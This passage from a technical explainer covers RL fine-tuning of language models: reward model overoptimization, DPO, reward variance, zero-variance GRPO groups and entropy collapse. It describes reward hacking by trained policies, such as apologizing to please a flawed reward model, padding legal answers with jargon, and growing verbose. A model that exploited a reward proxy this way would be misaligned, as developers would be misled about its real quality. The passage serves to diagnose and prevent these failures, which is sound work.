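and the gold reward there is βd. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start.

The table below shows an invented RL run with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but its curve bends much less than the gold score's, so for illustration the proxy column uses the same formula with β = 0.05.

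| d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.46 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.85 | 0.39 |

From d = 4.48 to d = 10, the proxy reward doubles and the gold reward falls by more than half. In the RL runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time. Under that approximation, the run doubles in length between d = 3 and d = 6, while the gold reward in the table stays within 0.06 of its peak. The gold curve would look flat over that range, which is a real plateau, and then decline.

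Quality can keep improving while the gap between proxy and gold reward widens. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If both parts are normally distributed and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward on average and widens the gap by 0.25, however high the proxy score goes.

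Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

### What moved the peak and what did not

Larger reward models gave a later and higher peak. In the RL runs, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β moves the peak much later. In the invented run, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best gold reward from 0.90 to 1.55.

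More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but four times as many different comparisons did.

A 6B policy started with better answers than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that policy size generally has little effect on the location of the peak or the size of the gap.

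Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual safeguard against overoptimization, raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

A penalty can still reduce the damage by limiting how far the policy moves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for optimally trained models, the loss from using a proxy depends on the inverse of the penalty's strength and the proxy's mean squared error. The proof assumes that the proxy's errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a systematic preference for long answers.

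The KL penalty can also cause a plateau. If the penalty is strong enough, KL divergence stops growing because the added penalty would cancel any further gain in reward. If reward and KL divergence flatten together, a weaker penalty may let both rise again, though the gold reward won't necessarily follow.

These results all depend on a gold standard that is itself a reward model. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and may share errors. The labels also contained none of the disagreement found among people, and the setup leaves out mistakes by human raters, who may prefer an answer that only looks right.

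### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of existing answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy generates no new outputs during training, so DPO isn't reward-based training in the usual sense. But the policy contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

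In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. For gold reward they used a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written summary in the dataset.

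Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9B runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

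Policy size mattered more than in the RL experiment. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. This is probably because enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges its implicit reward model.

DPO can overoptimize even without newly generated outputs because ranked pairs cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose the starting model assigns answers A and B equal probability, and one person prefers A while another prefers B. DPO's loss is then at its lowest whenever the policy also assigns A and B equal probability. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between them, and also of one that almost always gives an answer C that nobody has ranked.

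Teams would have had little warning from the statistics they normally watch. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer and the quality of the policy's summaries.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

A team with a fixed set of comparisons needs to know how far it can safely optimize. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

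sqrt(min(ln M, K))

The argument treats each answer's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of m draws is about sqrt(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement requires sampling many more answers. A KL limit of K allows a policy to do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The comparison data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the quality of any others. The policy can gain only as much as the tighter limit allows.

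The KL limit should therefore grow with ln M, the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit leaves some of the data's value unused, and a higher one risks overoptimization. Doubling the data supports only about 0.69 more units of KL divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Preference data therefore has steeply diminishing returns, but once ln M is the tighter limit, only more data can raise the achievable gain.

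Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy could reach by selecting among them. For the smallest proxy, sqrt(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for sqrt(M) and 57% for M.

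Plain ln M did almost as well for that proxy, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. When the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, the formula still explained around 95% of the variation.

These results concern the height of the peak, while the advice on where to stop comes from the theory. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and involved no RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so ln M can't serve directly as a stopping point for an RL run. After finding the peak once by measurement, a team could use the formula to decide how much further to train when its dataset grows.

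### Errors among the best answers

A reward model can be accurate on average and still make the errors that matter most. Early in training, the policy produces answers of all qualities, and the reward model only has to distinguish bad answers from decent ones. As the policy improves, the reward model must increasingly rank good answers against better ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors among top-ranked answers dominate the outcome.

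Their model of training ranks the starting policy's answers by true quality, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under a KL penalty of strength β (unrelated to the β in the earlier formulas), the optimal policy for a reward u multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, the best-scoring 10% of answers receive 63% of the probability.

Suppose a reward model ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but puts the better half in reverse order. With a strong penalty, training still helps, because the policy moves away from the worse half. By the formula, its win rate against the starting model climbs from 50% to about 63% at β = 0.2. With weaker penalties, the win rate falls back towards 50%, because the policy concentrates on the middling answers that the reward model scores highest. A reward model that instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better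 half correctly also misranks half of the answers, but it doesn't cause overoptimization, and the win rate approaches 100% as the penalty weakens.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8B model with GRPO, using rubrics as rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as naming the correct diagnosis, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and later judged the trained models. The initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, and good answers often meet the same criteria, so the lower figure does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

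They then refined the rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare excellent answers and add criteria that separated them. With four pairs of excellent answers from a diverse set of models, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 47.9%. Training on these rubrics gave a win rate of 34.4% on health questions, compared with 21.7% for the initial rubrics. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, both in win rate and on a separate benchmark with criteria written by experts. With refined rubrics, the decline came much later. The benchmark result matters because GPT-4.1 both produced the rubrics and judged the win rates.

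A reward model that passes a test on ordinary answers may still fail during training. A better test measures accuracy separately on answers from a late checkpoint or a stronger model.

### Checking with a second reward model and with people

The easiest check is to score checkpoints with a reward model that the policy was not trained against. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized the policy against the first model and used the second only for measurement. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score.

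The divergence shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to its own reward model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the people who ranked the answers preferred confident or long ones, both models will have learned this preference and both scores will rise together. As in the noise example, the scores can diverge somewhat while quality is still improving. Divergence becomes worrying when the second score levels off or falls.

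Human comparisons can show whether quality has peaked if they cover the right checkpoints. A team can save checkpoints at evenly spaced values of d, such as KL divergences of 4, 16, 36 and 64, and ask people to compare the checkpoints' answers to new prompts. Comparing only the start and end of training can miss a peak. In the invented run, the last checkpoint in the table still scores above the starting policy, though its gain is less than half of the peak gain.

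Comparing checkpoints directly with each other is more sensitive than comparing each with the starting model. Suppose an earlier checkpoint beats the starting model in 70% of comparisons and a later one in 65%. With 500 independent comparisons each, the difference is only 1.7 times its standard error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates the odds that one answer beats another from their difference in quality, the earlier checkpoint would beat the later one 55.7% of the time. With 500 direct comparisons, half as many in total, that result would be 2.6 standard errors from an even split.

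Many teams replace the human judges with a language model, which adds another proxy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates and could rank models in the wrong order. A small set of human-labelled comparisons was enough to estimate the judge's errors and correct most of the bias.

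Fresh comparisons can also repair the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd × ln k to the final gold reward, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7B gold model. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest.

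### Looking at the outputs

Reading outputs from several checkpoints often reveals what the policy is exploiting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more, and the training run collapsed. Counting apologies per answer would have exposed the problem while the reward curve still looked good.

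*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme case in legal reasoning. The proxy reward gave higher scores for surface features such as citations and legal jargon, and the policy produced more of them until its outputs reached the length limit. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Stopping sooner would not have helped, because the true reward had made no early gain.

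Answer length is worth plotting separately because people tend to prefer longer answers and reward models learn this preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that many evaluations correct for length for this reason. A simple correction is to compare only answers of similar length. If the gain then disappears, the policy has mostly learned to write longer answers.

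Passing this test does not rule out overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO's training objective, and win rates still rose and then fell. The policy can exploit other features, including ones nobody has thought to measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that too much training can make a model verbose, flattering or rigid even when no measurement shows reward hacking.

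### Win rates that have no room to rise

A win rate can level off while the model is still improving if the opponent is too weak. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in quality between the two sides. The table shows three checkpoints, each better than the last by one unit, against two fixed opponents.

| Checkpoint's quality | Win rate against an opponent at 0 | Win rate against an opponent at 4 |
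|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |

The last improvement adds 1.1 points against the weak opponent and 23.1 points against the strong one. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, these gains are about 1.6 and 7.7 times their standard errors. The model has improved by the same amount in both columns, but the improvement is easy to see only against the stronger opponent.

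More comparisons can make up for a weak opponent, but the number needed to detect a small improvement grows quickly as the win rate nears 100%. It is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. At 95%, a team needs about five times as many comparisons as at 50%, and at 99% about 25 times as many.

An opponent can also be too strong. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When that opponent was OpenAI's o3, it beat all the other models on about 500 of 750 prompts. Those prompts could not separate the other models, so about two thirds of the evaluation was wasted. An opponent of similar strength, such as a recent checkpoint of the same model, is usually more informative.

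The judge's errors can also lower the highest win rate a model can reach. If a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever side wrote it, a model that always gives the better answer has a measured win rate of only 80%. A win rate that levels off near 80% may therefore be saturated, even though it is well below 100%. The errors also shrink every true change in win rate by 40%, which makes real progress harder to distinguish from noise.

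Rating each answer separately on a numerical scale can also fail to distinguish between good answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, rating answers from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of pairs tied. When the researchers instead asked it which of two answers was better, only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs tied. Ties between ratings would also weaken the learning signal during GRPO training.

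When a win rate goes flat, a team can run the same checkpoints against a stronger opponent, with the prompts and judge unchanged. If later checkpoints now win more often than earlier ones, the old win rate had saturated. If they win less often, the model was getting worse but could still beat the weak opponent as often as before, and the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

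## Groups of answers that all receive the same reward

Reward-based training works by comparing answers, so it slows or stops when every answer to a prompt receives nearly the same reward, even if that reward is accurate. With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens when the model always fails a problem or always solves it. The training curve can flatten in either case, but the two cases need opposite fixes.

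### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training speed also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how much rewards vary across the answers the policy is likely to give. For one prompt, it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers.

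Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never gives D. The true order, from worst to best, is D, A, B, C. Two invented reward models score them like this:

| Reward model | D | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Second | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 5 of 6 |

In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per answer, the first update to C's parameter is proportional to C's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. That product is 0.003 with the first reward model and 0.21 with the second, so the policy initially learns to prefer C about 60 times as fast with the second model, even though it is less accurate. Both models' rewards range from 0 to 1, but the first model uses nearly all of that range to separate D from the other answers, and the policy hardly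 ever produces D.

The main theorem covers policies that generate text token by token, as language models do. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Low variance makes the objective flat, meaning that small changes to the model's parameters barely change the expected reward. The proof also shows that the slope can't grow quickly, which rules out a flat start followed by a rapid rise. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

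A second theorem, for policies with one parameter per answer, shows that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly, by giving a high reward to one good answer that the policy already produces sometimes. The theorem proves that such reward models exist but does not show how common they are.

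GRPO partly compensates for low variance, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. The division also enlarges any noise in those differences, and it can't help when all the rewards are identical.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia model, using the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five proxies on different mixes of answers and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On the policy's own answers, the first five had accuracies of 59 to 66% and variances of 0.31 to 0.63, while the sixth had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.11. Training with the sixth raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies did.

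In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised true quality, as measured by ArmoRM, faster than training on ArmoRM's own scores, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training on a proxy, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the overoptimization Gao and colleagues had described.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in true quality, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built as an extreme case, so the exact values mean little.

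A further experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. For every policy, training with the reward model that had the highest reward variance produced the largest increase in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

Since reward variance depends on the policy, it also changes as the policy learns. Right-or-wrong rewards show this most clearly.

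### How often all the rollouts agree

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a reward of 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p). The variance is largest at a success rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at 99%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is also largest when half the rollouts are correct.

In practice GRPO sees only a finite group. If the G rollouts are independent, the chance that all are correct is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The two events can't happen together, so the chance of a *zero-variance group*, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also derives, is

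p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | All correct | All wrong | Zero variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 0% | 66.3% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0% | 92.3% |

More than half the groups give no signal once the success rate p rises above about 92% or falls below about 8%. When p is near 100%, the share of groups of size G that contain both right and wrong answers is roughly G(1 − p), so halving the failure rate roughly halves the number of useful groups. Larger groups are less likely to receive identical rewards, so using them may help training get past a plateau, but they require more rollouts.

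The model can still learn a good deal from the remaining mixed groups. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one has +0.38. Near the maximum score, learning therefore becomes infrequent and uneven before it stops.

The average reward alone doesn't determine how many groups have zero variance. A model that solves each problem half the time has an average reward of 50%, and fewer than 1% of its groups have zero variance. A model that solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time has the same average, but 92% of its groups have zero variance.

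### What training logs show

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a standard GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8%) produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. Those steps used more than 46 million tokens, or about 580 per rollout if each step handled one problem. That is a plausible length for a solution, so the percentages probably count individual groups.

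These steps could still change the model, because the KL penalty kept pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

Yu and colleagues interpret the increase as a failure that persists during training. But their figures combine all-correct and all-wrong groups, so the same trend would appear if the model were steadily mastering its training problems. If every problem had the same success rate, a zero-variance share of 58.8% would mean a success rate of either 93.6% or 6.4%.

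A combined count can still be informative. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the Advantage Collapse Rate as the share of zero-variance groups and reports rates of 28 to 45% in its GRPO runs. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This doesn't show that zero-variance groups caused low accuracy, because a small model given hard problems will have many all-wrong groups and low final accuracy anyway.

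Counting the all-wrong groups separately gives a clearer sign of trouble, because a rising share of all-correct groups is expected when the model succeeds on the training problems. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35% of problems produced only wrong rollouts in runs with 1.5B and 7B models. When they compared two versions of GRPO at successive checkpoints, the all-wrong share had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test performance. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of training because the model almost never succeeded.

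### A rule for telling a stall from an exhausted task

Verma's book offers a simple rule for interpreting a flat reward curve. If all the answers within most groups receive the same reward, training has stalled and the team should change the reward function. If rewards still vary within groups and the average reward is near a high ceiling, the model has learned what it can from the task and the team should stop training.

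The formula shows that the second pattern can't occur near 100% with a right-or-wrong reward and groups of eight. At an average success rate of 95%, at least 66% of groups are expected to be unanimous. Differences in difficulty between problems only raise that share, because the curve p^8 + (1 − p)^8 bends upwards. A model that has mastered its training problems will therefore look stalled under this rule, and a team that follows it will change a reward that worked.

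Verma's own run training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, illustrates this. He used eight rollouts per problem, and the model's test score rose from 81.7% to 93.0% after 50 steps, 94.6% after 100 and 94.9% after 250. He describes the task as saturated and says the run should have ended sooner. But if the success rate during training was similar, about two thirds of the groups were unanimous, and the run would have counted as a stall under his rule.

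Even so, his reading of this run is reasonable. Between steps 100 and 250, the model gained three correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems, which is well within the noise. Those scores can't show whether the model was still improving at harder mathematics.

Another of Verma's runs contradicts the other half of the rule. A 32B model was training on hard competition problems, again with eight rollouts each, and about 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss because every rollout was wrong. The team had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning steadily.

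The average of 0.48 also shows that the problems differed greatly in difficulty. If all had been equally hard, with 70% of steps entirely wrong, the remaining steps would have averaged at most about 0.15. The training set mixed problems that were far too hard for the model with others that it solved about half the time. Most of the compute went to problems from which the model learned nothing, but the rest still provided a training signal.

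An earlier chapter of the same book contains the better diagnostic, which is to log the all-correct and all-wrong shares separately. The combinations can be read as follows:

| All-correct share | All-wrong share | Likely state of training |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model has mastered most of its training problems |
| Low | High | Most problems are too hard for it, or the scoring is broken |
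| High | High | Few problems of intermediate difficulty remain |
| Low | Low | The reward still separates rollouts, so a flat curve has another cause |

Broken scoring is worth checking for early. Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, limited outputs to 256 tokens, which cut off every rollout before it finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% were cut off and the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles.

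A high all-correct share describes only the training problems, and in some experiments test scores kept rising after the training reward was full.

### Discarding unanimous groups

*Dynamic sampling*, part of the DAPO recipe, removes zero-variance groups and draws more problems until the batch contains enough mixed ones. Every group in the update then provides a signal, but the discarded rollouts still used compute. If a share u of groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − u) times as many groups on average. Yu and colleagues measured a share of 58.8%, which means 2.4 times as many groups.

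Filtering also distorts the average reward if a team calculates it only from the groups it keeps. These figures again assume groups of eight and one success rate for all problems:

| True success rate | Groups generated per group kept | Average reward after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 76% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 85% |
| 99% | 12.9 | 87% |

Each group that survives the filter has at least one wrong answer, so the filtered average cannot exceed seven eighths, or 87.5%. Between the last two rows, the failure rate falls by four fifths, but the filtered average rises by only two points because the filter has saturated the metric. Calculating the average and the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups before filtering avoids this.

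Evidence that dynamic sampling raises final scores is mixed. According to Verma, DAPO's developers reported beating R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, on AIME with half the training steps. But DAPO made four changes to GRPO at once, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling contributed. In the ScaleRL experiments, dropping zero-variance groups made no clear difference in the longer comparisons.

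### Choosing different problems

A team can avoid wasting rollouts on mastered problems by skipping them before generating any answers. Yu and colleagues describe one such method, GRESO, which uses past rewards to predict which problems will be uninformative and skips them.

One perfect group is weak evidence that a model has mastered a problem. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will get eight out of eight about 17% of the time, so dropping every problem after one perfect group would discard some that the model could still learn much from. It is safer to decide using a running estimate of the success rate over several groups. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the range in which groups reliably provide a signal.

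Harder problems can restore the mixture of right and wrong answers, but *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that good ones often require expert effort and reliable checking. The problems can also be too hard for the model. In Verma's first serious attempt at RL, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not solve any of the problems.

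For problems that are too hard, partial credit can give wrong answers different rewards. A coding reward might equal the share of tests that a program passes, so that a nearly correct program scores higher than one that fails every test. But partial credit is an imperfect proxy for correctness. Verma gave a search agent partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, and the agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

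Another approach varies the number of rollouts per problem. AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, starts with eight. If all eight are wrong, it adds two at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. It also discards some of the wrong rollouts in groups where they dominate. For all-correct groups, it replaces the observed success rate with a more cautious estimate, (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of correct rollouts out of n. Eight out of eight then counts as 90%, which gives each rollout a positive advantage.

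AERO used 48% less training compute than GRPO for the 1.5B model and 47% less for the 7B model, with the same maximum number of rollouts. Its test scores were equal or slightly better. AERO combines several changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the saving.

### Recovering a signal from solved problems

Several methods from 2026 try to keep learning from problems that the model already solves. Making the rewards differ is easy, but the differences also have to contain useful information. In one test, *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, includes a random score in each rollout's reward. Almost all groups then have some reward variance, so dynamic sampling keeps them, although the random scores teach the robot nothing.

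He and colleagues add invented rewards when they calculate a group's mean and standard deviation. If eight correct rollouts share a group with one invented reward of 0.5, the mean falls to 0.94 and each real rollout gets an advantage of about +0.35. In an all-wrong group, the invented rewards are slightly positive, so every real rollout gets a negative advantage. Accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with GRPO for models from 0.5B to 14B. Because the method changes both all-correct and all-wrong groups, we can't tell from these gains how much the solved problems contributed.

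Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models only on MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and compared several ways of restoring a signal. The most effective way was to generate two of the eight rollouts by asking the policy to write an incorrect solution. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks for mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

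| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong rollouts | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| GRPO with two zeros added to the reward statistics | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with three zeros added | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Adding zero rewards creates positive advantages without adding any wrong answers, much like the invented rewards He and colleagues used for all-correct groups. On the 4B model, this did worse than standard GRPO. Adding deliberately wrong solutions helped both models, which supports the view that the content of the wrong answers matters. But almost half of the 4B model's average gain over GRPO came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which standard GRPO had scored below the starting model. On the 2025 AIME, training with the wrong solutions gave a slightly lower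 score than GRPO, 25.5% against 27.4%.

Standard GRPO training on these supposedly exhausted problems also raised the 4B model's score on the 2025 AIME from 13.1% to 27.4%. The selection rule probably explains part of this gain. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of getting it right in all eight attempts, as the rule requires. Such a problem will still produce a group with both right and wrong answers about a third of the time, so the training set contained more signal than its description suggests.

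Liang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Mixed-CUTS, which makes the solutions more varied by generating half of each group with tokens chosen at random from those the model considers likely. With a right-or-wrong reward, however, this creates a signal only when some of the altered rollouts are wrong, because eight different correct solutions still receive the same reward.

In their own test, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME after training on the MATH training set with Mixed-CUTS, compared with 26.6% with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues trained on solved problems alone, Mixed-CUTS scored 10.7%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO, though it beat GRPO on average for the 1.7B model. The full MATH set also includes problems that the model sometimes fails. Mixed-CUTS may need such problems, or it may be sensitive to settings that differed between the two studies.

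## Entropy collapse: when a model stops trying different answers

A training run can plateau even when every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. One suspected cause is *entropy collapse*, in which policy entropy falls to nearly zero early in training. The model then produces much the same solutions and rarely tries a new approach that the reward could reinforce. The best-known evidence is in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a formula for the score at which such a run levels off.

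### A formula that turns entropy into a score

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty and removed groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong. They measured entropy on the training prompts.

Entropy dropped steeply at the start and then crept towards zero, while test scores rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added only about 7% of the gain in score.

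For each run without measures to control entropy, this formula fitted the results closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, so the predicted ceiling is b − a. With the illustrative values a = 0.15 and b = 0.80, the ceiling is 0.65:

| Entropy | Predicted score | Points below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
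| 1.0 | 39.2% | 25.8 |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 64.2% | 0.8 |
| 0 | 65.0% | 0 |

According to the formula, a 0.01 fall in entropy adds about 0.41 points to the score when entropy is 1, and still adds 0.15 points when entropy is close to zero. The formula therefore implies that the score levels off because hardly any entropy is left.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of their Qwen2.5 runs and predicted scores for the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The formula is limited as a forecast because it only converts entropy into a score. Predicting a later score requires knowing the later entropy or assuming it reaches zero, and the formula can't be used to predict when it will reach zero.

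The constants changed smoothly with model size and also depended on the training data. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under three RL algorithms, but those algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate advantages. In the ScaleRL experiments, larger batches and longer outputs raised the ceiling, so b − a is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the model.

The close fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. Entropy falls and the score rises steadily, and any two such series plotted against each other will lie close to some smooth curve. The exponential shape is also hard to test at low entropy. In the example, the curve stays within 0.2 points of a straight line between entropies of 0.3 and 0.

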